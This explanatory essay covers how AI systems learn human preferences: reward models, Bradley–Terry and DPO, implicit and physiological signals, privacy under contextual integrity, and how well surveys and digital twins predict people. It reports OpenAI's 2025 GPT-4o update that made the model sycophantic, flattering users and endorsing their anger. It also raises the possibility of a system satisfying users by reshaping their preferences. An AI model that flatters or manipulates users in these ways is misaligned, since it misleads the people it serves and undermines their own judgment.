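# Intrusiveness and Fidelity in Learning Human Preferences

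## How AI systems learn what people want

In AI development, preference learning means finding out what people want from a system and adjusting the system to provide it. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on large language models, which first learn to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This makes the models fluent, but the text includes plenty that is rude, useless or false, and next-word prediction does not favour the good over the bad. So developers gather evidence about which outputs people prefer and tune the models on it.

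For some tasks, developers can train AI systems without human judgments, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

A preference signal is any observation of a person used as evidence of what that person wants. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting chatbots to individual users, treats satisfaction as a judgment of the user's that neither the model nor any outside program can observe directly. A developer has to infer it from what the user says and does.

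### Five kinds of signal

A stated preference is something a person says they want in a survey, an interview or an instruction. For example, a student might type an instruction into a chatbot's settings to keep replies short and formal. On its privacy site, Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists users' custom styles and conversation preferences among the data it may use to improve its models.

A user who clicks the thumbs-down button on a chatbot's draft is giving a rating, an explicit judgment of one particular output. Picking the better of two drafts shown side by side also counts as a rating.

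Chatbot users usually don't click a rating button, but they may cut a paragraph from a draft before sending it, or ask the chatbot to try again with less grovelling. The preferences a developer can infer from such choices are called revealed preferences, and follow-up messages are a rich source of them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." They trained models on 14,000 real conversations by comparing how probable each word of an answer was before and after the model saw the user's next message. One model's win rate on a standard chatbot test rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' follow-ups helped on short questions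 but not on longer, more complex ones.

The student meant her complaint for the chatbot and was probably not thinking about training data. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback because it comes from behaviour or bodily responses that the person did not offer as feedback. The term also covers passive monitoring and physiological signals. Passive monitoring records a person continuously without requiring them to do anything. For example, software on the student's laptop might log her keystrokes, her pause before accepting the draft, and the other window she switched to in between. Physiological signals are measurements of the body, such as a webcam's estimate of which line of the draft she is looking at, or its detection of a frown.

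Broadly, the later kinds are more intrusive because they reveal more of what she has not chosen to disclose and cannot easily withhold. They are attractive because they may offer greater fidelity, meaning a closer match to what she will choose or would endorse on reflection. Does this greater intrusion produce systems that serve people better?

### From a comparison to a trained system

The standard method starts with ratings, particularly comparisons. Lambert points out that judging an answer is far easier than writing one, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a simple choice between two answers is still the most common form of human feedback in this kind of training.

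*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other is "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A rater picks the first. The question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer then become one record in the training data.

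Many thousands of such records go into fitting a reward model, a second model whose job is to score outputs. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer on top that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

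$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the polite answer scores 3 and the curt one scores 2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the polite answer wins about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

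Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that people judge answers with random error. Each time a person looks at an answer, its apparent worth is its true score plus an error, and the person picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. This account treats the 27% of choices that favor the curt answer as mistakes, but they could equally come from people who like curt emails, and a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices cannot distinguish the two.

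To fit the reward model, the computer calculates a penalty for each record, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice. If they gave that choice a 73% probability, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater had instead picked the curt answer, to which the scores gave 27%, the penalty would have been 1.31. The computer adjusts the reward model, record after record, to reduce the total penalty.

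The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

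In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a separate reward model is unnecessary, because the change in an answer's probability relative to the starting model can serve as its score. Their method, DPO, puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the model ranked the pair in the wrong order.

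Both methods combine many influences into one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen. Training then optimizes the model heavily for that number, so the choice of signals that go into it also matters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update included several changes, so the problem can't be attributed to the clicks alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

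### One formula for clicks, frowns and ratings

A click is not a comparison between two answers, and a frown is even less like one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to treat them all alike. Their work concerns robots, but the idea is general: whatever a person does, regard it as a choice from a set of options, made more or less rationally in the light of what the person wants. In its simpler form the formula is

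$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $c^*$ is what the person did and $C$ is the set of things they could have done. The function ψ, which the paper calls the grounding, translates each option into something the system might do, because only the system's behaviour has a score $r$. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two answers to choose from, no translation needed and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

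The off switch shows why the translation step is useful, because pressing it can be read as a comparison even though it doesn't look like one. A person who switches off a robot could have done nothing and let it carry on with its plan, so the press amounts to a preference for the robot stopping where it is rather than continuing.

Clicks fit this framework easily. If the student sees three drafts and clicks one, the options are the three drafts (and perhaps closing the window), and each click stands for receiving that draft. For the frown, a developer might take the options to be frowning and keeping a straight face. Jeon and colleagues do not discuss faces, but their treatment of praise and punishment can be applied here. People tend to punish a robot for falling short of what they expected, so punishment stands for the behaviour the person expected, and praise stands for what the robot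 actually did. On this reading, a frown stands for the draft the student had hoped for.

The mathematics still applies even though people don't choose to frown the way they choose a draft, because it requires only that frowns be more likely when drafts disappoint. The weak point is that the developer has to guess the options, the grounding and β, none of which is visible in the recording. If the user frowned because the sun was on the screen, the guess was wrong and the system learns something false about her taste in emails. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that with a bad enough model of the person, a robot could infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

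Their formula also combines signals by multiplying their probabilities, and the arithmetic shows much of the appeal of intimate measurement. For example, a system might start with even odds that the student prefers short drafts or long ones, with the preferred kind scoring one point higher in either case. She picks a short draft over a long one. With β = 1, this raises the probability that she prefers short drafts from 50% to 73%. A camera then records her frowning at a long draft. Frowns are unreliable, so they get a β of 0.2. Alone, the frown would raise the probability from 50% to only 55%; combined with her choice, it brings the figure to 77%. That gain would hardly justify a camera, but a camera runs all day, and ten such frowns combined with her choice would bring the probability to 95% without her answering any questions.

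The rule assumes that each signal is independent of the others once her preference is fixed. But if one headache causes ten frowns, they amount to a single observation, and it is about the headache. Jeon and colleagues allow a system to consider burdens, such as the time a person spends, when it decides which kind of feedback to ask for. A developer could include intrusion in the same way, but no one knows what value to give it.

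### Who supplies the signals

OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* names four sources of human feedback: AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), employees, and users whose settings allow it. Trainers and red teamers give feedback as a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers, engaged through data work platforms, who do "preference selection," safety evaluation, and adversarial testing. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000 and says much of the first batches is thrown away. Paid raters work from detailed instructions, so their choices partly reflect what the company wants.

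Ordinary users supply signals while doing something else. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, states that the company may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs. The equivalent document for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), covers chats from users who send feedback or otherwise choose to allow the use of their data. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out of training may still provide an entire conversation for training by pressing thumbs-down.

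Employees are a third group. Anthropic's summary mentions data from its staff's use of internal models. Meta went much further with its Model Capability Initiative, which captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' work computers to train AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta suspended the program after staff protests and an internal leak of the collected data.

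The last group is bystanders, who may never have used the system. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that enters a building and finds a paved path and a spotless carpet. The robot can infer that people have been walking around the carpet and that it should too, so it learns from people who never met it. Chatbots have bystanders as well. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from training, but text that a user copies into the chat may be included. If the student pastes in the professor's email, the student's privacy settings apply to the professor's words, as they do to the rest of the conversation.

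## What makes a preference signal intrusive, and what makes it faithful

A signal's intrusiveness depends on seven things: whether the person knows it is being collected, whether they can withhold it, what else it reveals, how continuously it is collected, whether it identifies them, whether it captures other people, and whether it involves their body. For example, when a student pastes a professor's email into a chatbot, the professor did not choose to send it to an AI company and had no way to stop it.

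Mouse tracking does badly on several of these criteria. Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021), in *My Mouse, My Rules*, point out that a website can log a visitor's cursor silently, even in the browser's private mode, and that visitors have no easy way to opt out. To test what such a log reveals, they recorded 1,467 consenting participants as each looked over one page of Google results and clicked on something to buy. A small neural network learned to guess age group (above or below 35) and gender from these recordings, which averaged only 25 cursor positions each. Given one random person from each group, it would correctly tell which was which about 71% of the time for age and 65% for gender, compared with 50% by chance. That is too weak to reveal much about any single visitor, but it is still information that visitors did not mean to disclose by moving the mouse.

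A person may also know about a signal and still be unable to withhold it. If the student knows that her webcam is scoring her expressions, she can try to keep a straight face, but she probably can't do it for a whole evening. Continuous recording makes withholding harder. For *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) collected a month of phone use from 20 people, totaling 1,800 hours of screen time, or about three hours per person per day. A record that long includes whatever happened that month, even things unrelated to what the person wants from software.

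A preference signal can also capture information about people other than the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that takes continuous screenshots and turns them into written guesses about the user. It found the first author a place to rent a suit after a friend's wedding invitation appeared on the screen, so its data included the friend's plans.

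Removing names does not always prevent identification. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined published interviews in which 125 scientists described their use of AI. Twenty-four of them mentioned published work. Using widely available language models with web search, Li matched six of the 24 to specific publications, some of them theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

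Contact with the body is the hardest component of intrusiveness to justify separately. A brain recording is intrusive largely because the wearer can't control the signal and it reveals things beyond the task, and other components already cover both. Contact can still occur without revealing much, as it would with a wristband that only counted taps.

### Intrusiveness and burden

Burden is the time and effort a signal requires from the person. A 200-question survey about email style is a burden, but the student can skip any question she dislikes and stop at any point. A screen recorder requires no effort once it is running, but it captures her bank balance along with her drafts. In their phone study, Shaikh and colleagues considered it impractical and expensive to ask people to annotate everything they do, so their software collects screenshots and a model writes the labels afterwards.

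Each survey question takes effort to answer, but it also gives the person a chance to refuse. A developer who removes the questions removes those chances too. Less effort doesn't always mean more intrusion, however. Choosing between two short drafts takes little effort and isn't very intrusive, while a long session in a brain-recording cap is both demanding and intrusive.

### Contextual integrity

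A signal can be intrusive without being wrong to collect. A blood test reveals things that a patient did not choose to share and cannot hold back, yet few people object to their doctor ordering one. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the theory of contextual integrity, an influential account of when a flow of information is wrong. On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or control over one's data, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example that many people would accept a doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but not selling the same records to a marketing company.

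Nissenbaum describes each norm with five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which it is shared. Consent is one such principle; others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion. When the professor writes to the student about a late assignment, both probably assume that the email stays between them. When the student pastes it into a chatbot, three of the five parameters change without the professor being told: the sender is now the student, the recipient is a company, and the terms are the student's privacy settings.

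Nissenbaum presumes that such a change is a violation, then tests that presumption by comparing how the old and new practices affect the interests of the people involved, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. In her example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, professors who expect a company to keep their emails might write more guardedly, and students would learn less from them.

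Under the theory, an information flow can also be wrong even if it is barely intrusive. If the student freely gives a draft a thumbs-down, the click reveals little, but it would still be wrong for the company to send the rating to her university as evidence that a chatbot wrote her email.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does not fit preference learning neatly, because use is not one of its five parameters. When a company uses a chat to answer a student and later to train a model, the same recipient has the same information, and only the use has changed. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. One could instead write the use into the transmission principle ("only to answer my question"). Without either change, the theory does not account for the step that turns a conversation into a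 preference signal.

Nissenbaum also favours established norms by default, because they tend to reflect a settled compromise between interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since powerful people may have set the norms. For training on chats, there is hardly an established norm to favour.

Inference raises the greatest difficulty. The retailer Target used purchase records to infer which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold the purchase records does not settle what a company may do with the inferred pregnancy, which must be assessed separately. But a mouse click or a brainwave means nothing to most people until someone interprets it, so no norm governs it when a device records it. She calls such signals "data primitives" and argues that consenting to their collection is not a meaningful choice, because choosing requires understanding what one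 is agreeing to. Passive monitoring and physiological measurement collect mostly data primitives.

One attempt to implement the theory in software shows another gap. The screenshot assistant from Shaikh and colleagues includes a filter that estimates whether the user would expect an item to be recorded, and discards it if not. The filter considers only the user's expectations, though the friend who sent the wedding invitation may have had different ones.

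### Four hard cases

The table applies the seven components to four cases that are difficult to place.

| | Thumbs-up that sends the conversation | Two-hour life interview | EEG cap on a willing volunteer | Mouse log no one mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know? | Of the click, perhaps not of the rest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can they withhold it? | All or nothing | Question by question | Only by removing the cap | No |
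| What else does it reveal? | Whatever is in the chat | Life history and opinions | Gender, experience with the device | Rough age, gender |
| Is it continuous? | No | For two hours | While worn | Throughout the visit |
| Does it identify them? | Often, through the content | Often, through details | Yes | In controlled tests |
| Does it capture others? | Anyone the chat mentions | Family and friends | Rarely | No |
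| Does it touch the body? | No | No | Yes | No |

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a deliberate act, but it can give OpenAI the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, though it detaches the user's ID before using the conversation and does not combine it with the user's other chats. A user who rates the tone of one reply in a conversation about their divorce therefore also shares what they said about the divorce. Sharing could be optional, as it is in OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out models. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down there gives the user the option of sharing the conversation up to that point.

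The life interview comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and whether they, their relatives or their friends had been arrested. This is burdensome and very revealing, but participants knew what they were doing and could keep things back. Their relatives and friends had not approved any of the disclosures. Participants can also approve each answer separately and still disclose more than they would have chosen to. In several of the interviews that Li studied, the scientists gave details a few at a time, in reply to follow-up questions, and the combination identified them.

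An EEG cap records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The volunteer knows about it and can take it off, but cannot choose which facts the signal carries. From such recordings Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, could infer who the wearer was, their gender, and whether they had used such a device before. The review *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes work by Martinovic and colleagues, who used cheap consumer headsets to infer information about people's PINs, credit cards and acquaintances. The brain tends to respond more strongly to a password the person actually uses, so someone who controls what the wearer sees can test candidates. The volunteer agreed to wear the cap, and it is doubtful that this covers any of these inferences. (Whether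 it would count as valid consent in law is a separate question.)

The mouse log is intrusive mostly because the website doesn't tell users about it. It involves no physical contact and records little that looks sensitive. If the website disclosed the log and let users turn it off, much of the intrusion would disappear. Disclosure would help far less with the EEG cap, because the wearer already knows about it.

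So the five kinds of signal have no single ranking from mild to severe. One signal is plainly more intrusive than another only if it is at least as bad on every component and worse on at least one. The cap touches the body, while the mouse log runs without the person's knowledge, so neither is plainly worse. Ranking them requires weighting the components, and someone who hates secrecy will weight them differently from someone who hates the thought of a company recording their brain. Intrusiveness also varies greatly within each kind. A life interview collects stated preferences, supposedly the mildest kind, yet it reveals much more than a webcam that records only whether someone is looking at the screen.

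### Four senses of fidelity

Predictive fidelity is how well a signal predicts a person's later choices or ratings. An accuracy figure means little without a lower and an upper benchmark. Park and colleagues gave a language model each participant's interview and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model got 69.4% right. Always guessing the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, would have got 59.3%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 79.5% of their own answers. The model's accuracy was therefore halfway between that of the uninformed guess and people's consistency with themselves.

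Evaluative fidelity is how well a signal tracks what the person would endorse on reflection. Suppose the student always picks the more flattering of two comments on her essays, but at the end of the year wishes she had heard more criticism. Her picks were easy to predict but a poor guide to what she wanted. Researchers cannot observe reflective endorsement directly. They can ask people again later, or after giving them more information, but the answer is still a stated preference used as a proxy for reflective endorsement.

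Coverage concerns whose preferences a signal captures. The month of phone recordings came from 20 people, and even a large sample can represent some groups better than others. When Park and colleagues gave their model only demographic facts, its accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups. With interviews and survey answers combined, the difference fell to 5.2 points, which equals the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. In this case, richer data that people had knowingly supplied improved coverage.

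Outcome is whether the trained system serves people better, which doesn't follow automatically from the other three. For the screenshot assistant, Shaikh and colleagues first had 18 people judge guesses that the method drew from each person's email, and the participants rated about 76% of the guesses accurate. Five people then used the assistant for five days, and two asked to keep it. Only the second result concerns outcome, and five people is a small sample. Adding a signal may also make the outcome worse. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came after the company had added a new signal of what users approved of.

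### Which preferences should count

Evaluative fidelity depends on which preferences a system ought to serve. The philosopher Iason Gabriel considers the candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). A system could follow instructions literally, but the result may not be what the person wanted, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow the intention behind the instructions, but people's intentions can be misinformed or harmful.

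Revealed preferences are useful because the data already exist and a system can respond to them in real time. However, many goals can explain the same behaviour. If the student accepts the first draft, she may like it, be tired, or be short of time before the deadline. Choices also provide little information about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them and, following Amartya Sen, that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

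The natural alternative is idealised preferences, or what a person would want if they were well informed and reasoning well, which is close to what evaluative fidelity is about. But Gabriel points out that inferring informed preferences from observed ones requires a corrective filter, so the method is no longer purely empirical. Well-informed people can also want harmful things, which leads him to consider aligning AI with people's interests instead. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) face a similar difficulty in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. They distinguish stated and revealed preferences from "deep" ones, which would best satisfy a person's deep values, but set the deep ones aside as the hardest to elicit. Where deep preferences differ from what people say and do, they think developers should impose constraints that don't come from user data.

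This weakens the case for intimate signals. A camera may supply more evidence of how the student reacts, but someone still has to decide which reactions she would stand by. A frown sometimes reveals a regret that a click hides, and more signals give the developer more to compare. But treating the frown as truer than the click already requires a judgment about which one she would stand by, and the recording doesn't provide that judgment.

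Developers may choose which kind of preference to learn without noticing, because the choice comes with the method. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, as targeting revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases as targeting informed ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things and should not themselves be the target.

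The preferences being learned may also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system could then satisfy its users by changing what they want, and we could not distinguish this from serving them well by measuring only whether their preferences are satisfied.

### A worked example of bias and noise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users would, on reflection, prefer chatbot A, which answers and stops, to chatbot B, which ends every answer with a teaser. A's true advantage is +1 on some scale. The developer can run a survey or check an engagement log, which records how long people keep chatting.

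Both can go wrong through noise, which scatters individual records around their average, and through bias, which shifts the average itself. If $b$ is the bias, σ the standard deviation of individual records and $n$ the number of independent records, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

More records shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

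| | Bias | Standard deviation | Records | Expected estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0 | 4 | 100 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Engagement log | −1.5 | 2 | 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 0.002 | 1.5 |

The survey is imprecise, with a typical 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.8, but the developer would pick the right chatbot from it more than 99% of the time. The log's interval is much narrower, from −0.504 to −0.496, but it is centred on the wrong number, so the developer ships the teasers. Another million records would only narrow the interval further. Even eight survey answers would have a smaller typical error than the whole log, although with so few the developer would still pick the wrong chatbot about a quarter of the time.

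Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the same distinction as one between reliability (consistency) and validity (measuring the right thing), and they warn that developers still need to check validity when the sample is large. The bias in the log could arise because people keep reading things they would rather have skipped, a possibility Kleinberg and colleagues have modelled formally.

Using both sources doesn't help much if the developer weights each by its precision, as is standard. The survey gets a weight of 6.25 and the log 250,000, so the pooled estimate is −0.49996. Similarly, under Jeon and colleagues' rule for combining signals, a great many misread frowns can outweigh a few honest answers.

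The log would be the better source if its bias were smaller than 0.4 in either direction. With a bias of −0.1, its typical error would be 0.1, a quarter of the survey's. The choice therefore depends on the size of the bias, which the developer cannot measure from the log alone, however long it gets. The developer has to compare the log with another source, and even the small survey is enough. The difference between the two estimates is −1.5, with a standard error of 0.4, which shows that the log's estimate has a large error.

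## Surveys, interviews and ratings

The survey in the last example had no bias, but real surveys do. People misjudge themselves, try to look good, and say they would spend more than they do when the money is real. Still, there is some evidence about what a person wants that we can get only by asking.

Suppose the student tells her chatbot, "If I ever ask you to write a whole essay for me the night before it's due, talk me out of it." Her clicks could not have conveyed this, because she has not yet faced that night, and when she does, her behaviour will suggest the opposite preference. Stated preferences can cover situations that have not arisen. Developers can also use them to learn which impulses a person would rather a system ignored, which is close to what evaluative fidelity means.

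People can also give reasons, and a choice without a reason is easy to misread. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven datasets of choices between answers. In one, Community Alignment, an answer's chance of winning fell by 34 percentage points if it emphasised sustainability. A reward model trained on those choices could learn that people dislike environmental concern, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, which the raters could have explained if asked.

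### Errors of self-report

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own choices and offer plausible guesses instead. Shoppers in one of their studies compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

This is a problem for a developer who wants to know which feature of a draft won the student over. It is less of a problem for learning what she wants, since she can be wrong about why she liked a draft and still know that she wants to write better. Explanations also carry some information. Some Community Alignment raters explained why they picked an answer, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with features their software had found in the answers without using the explanations. About 60%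 matched at least one of the four features present, compared with 33% for four features picked at random. This measure is rough because a language model judged the matches and many of the explanations were brief.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The student may say on a survey that she wants blunt criticism because it sounds mature, and she is more likely to do so if her professor will see the results.

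Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they really pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%, so someone who would really pay $10 for an app says about $12. The bias was larger for expensive and specialty goods, which means a developer can't simply divide every answer by 1.21. Many marketers had assumed that indirect methods, such as inferring a price from choices between imaginary products, would be more accurate than asking outright. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that they overestimated real payments by more. (Better question design can reduce the bias, as a later section explains.)

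### Predicting people from what they say

Researchers can measure how much a person's self-description conveys by giving it to a language model and having the model answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. In the interview study described earlier, Park and colleagues also tried other kinds of self-description on the same survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct |
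|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| A random fifth of that interview | 67.1% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

A random fifth of the interview kept about three-quarters of its advantage over demographic facts, so much of what participants disclosed was redundant for this purpose. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because the fifth was drawn from throughout a much longer conversation.

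Interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict choices involving real money any better than demographic facts alone. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so there was something stable to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them under different incentives.

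Later studies found weaker results even for ordinary questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. Their accuracy score gives partial credit for close answers, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 gets 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built from 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

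The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, for instance at predicting which people would be more eager to share an article. But their answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès of twins from the same dataset, in which twins given 500 of a person's own answers were slightly less accurate (0.757) than twins given only demographic facts (0.765).

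*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that baseline twins reach an accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of people's consistency with themselves. If a few demographic facts predict answers nearly as well, the 88% is little evidence that the model has learned anything about the individual.

One likely reason Park and colleagues found so much more is that their interviews and the survey they were predicting both covered politics, religion and family. They removed overlapping questions, but estimated that participants' interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on tasks further from anything the person had talked about.

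Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested a harder case. They interviewed homeowners about windows and doors, then had digital twins predict each person's reactions to real advertisements that the interviews had not mentioned. Twins built from interviews predicted these reactions better than twins built from demographics. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions got longer and deeper answers than a fixed list of questions, but the resulting twins were no better. The follow-ups were more useful for discovering what customers needed. Giving the twin the person's response to one similar task helped it predict ratings.

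Accuracy also depends on how a model uses the answers it has. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a pricing task in which a small language model correctly predicted 57% of people's answers from their full survey transcripts. Accuracy rose to 62% when the researchers' software identified which survey answers were relevant to each prediction, without asking people any more questions.

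General self-descriptions are even weaker predictors of which chatbot answer someone will choose. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between chatbots and more than a thousand people, who also described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, gave these descriptions to GPT-4-turbo and had it predict users' choices between answers. It was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kim and colleagues caution that this was not a comprehensive analysis, and a newer model might predict better from the same text.

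Their own method instead learned from examples of a user's past choices, and reached about 70% with 50 examples. One PRISM user had said in an introduction that they used chatbots only for learning a language. Their choices, which were ratings given as knowingly as the introduction, showed that they also liked concise answers and disliked old-fashioned English and proverbs. These preferences make sense for a language learner, but few people would think to mention them in an introduction.

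The two-hour life interview is far more intimate than a list of past ratings, but participants could keep things back. Most people control their tone less carefully than their words, so a recorded interview can supply implicit feedback along with stated preferences. Deng and colleagues also analysed how their participants sounded, and found them more positive and assertive with a human interviewer than with an AI.

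### Comparisons and thumbs

When raters compare two answers, it matters less whether they are generous or harsh, because they still have to pick one. When users give a thumbs up or down, they judge a single answer against whatever standard they have in mind. Neither method records the reason for the choice or distinguishes mild approval from delight.

A rater can choose only among the answers on offer. If both answers recommend a luxury hotel, the student's choice between them can't show that she wanted a hostel. To study this limit, Movva and colleagues used software to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning after accounting for length. In PRISM, which drew its answers from 21 language models, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage.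 In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, the differences were more often about substance.

Raters are also inconsistent and disagree with one another. Reward models trained on the datasets averaged 0.77 at predicting which answer raters preferred, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Movva and colleagues treat this as roughly the best that such noisy data allow. Some of the apparent noise reflects differences in taste. For example, Community Alignment raters mostly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

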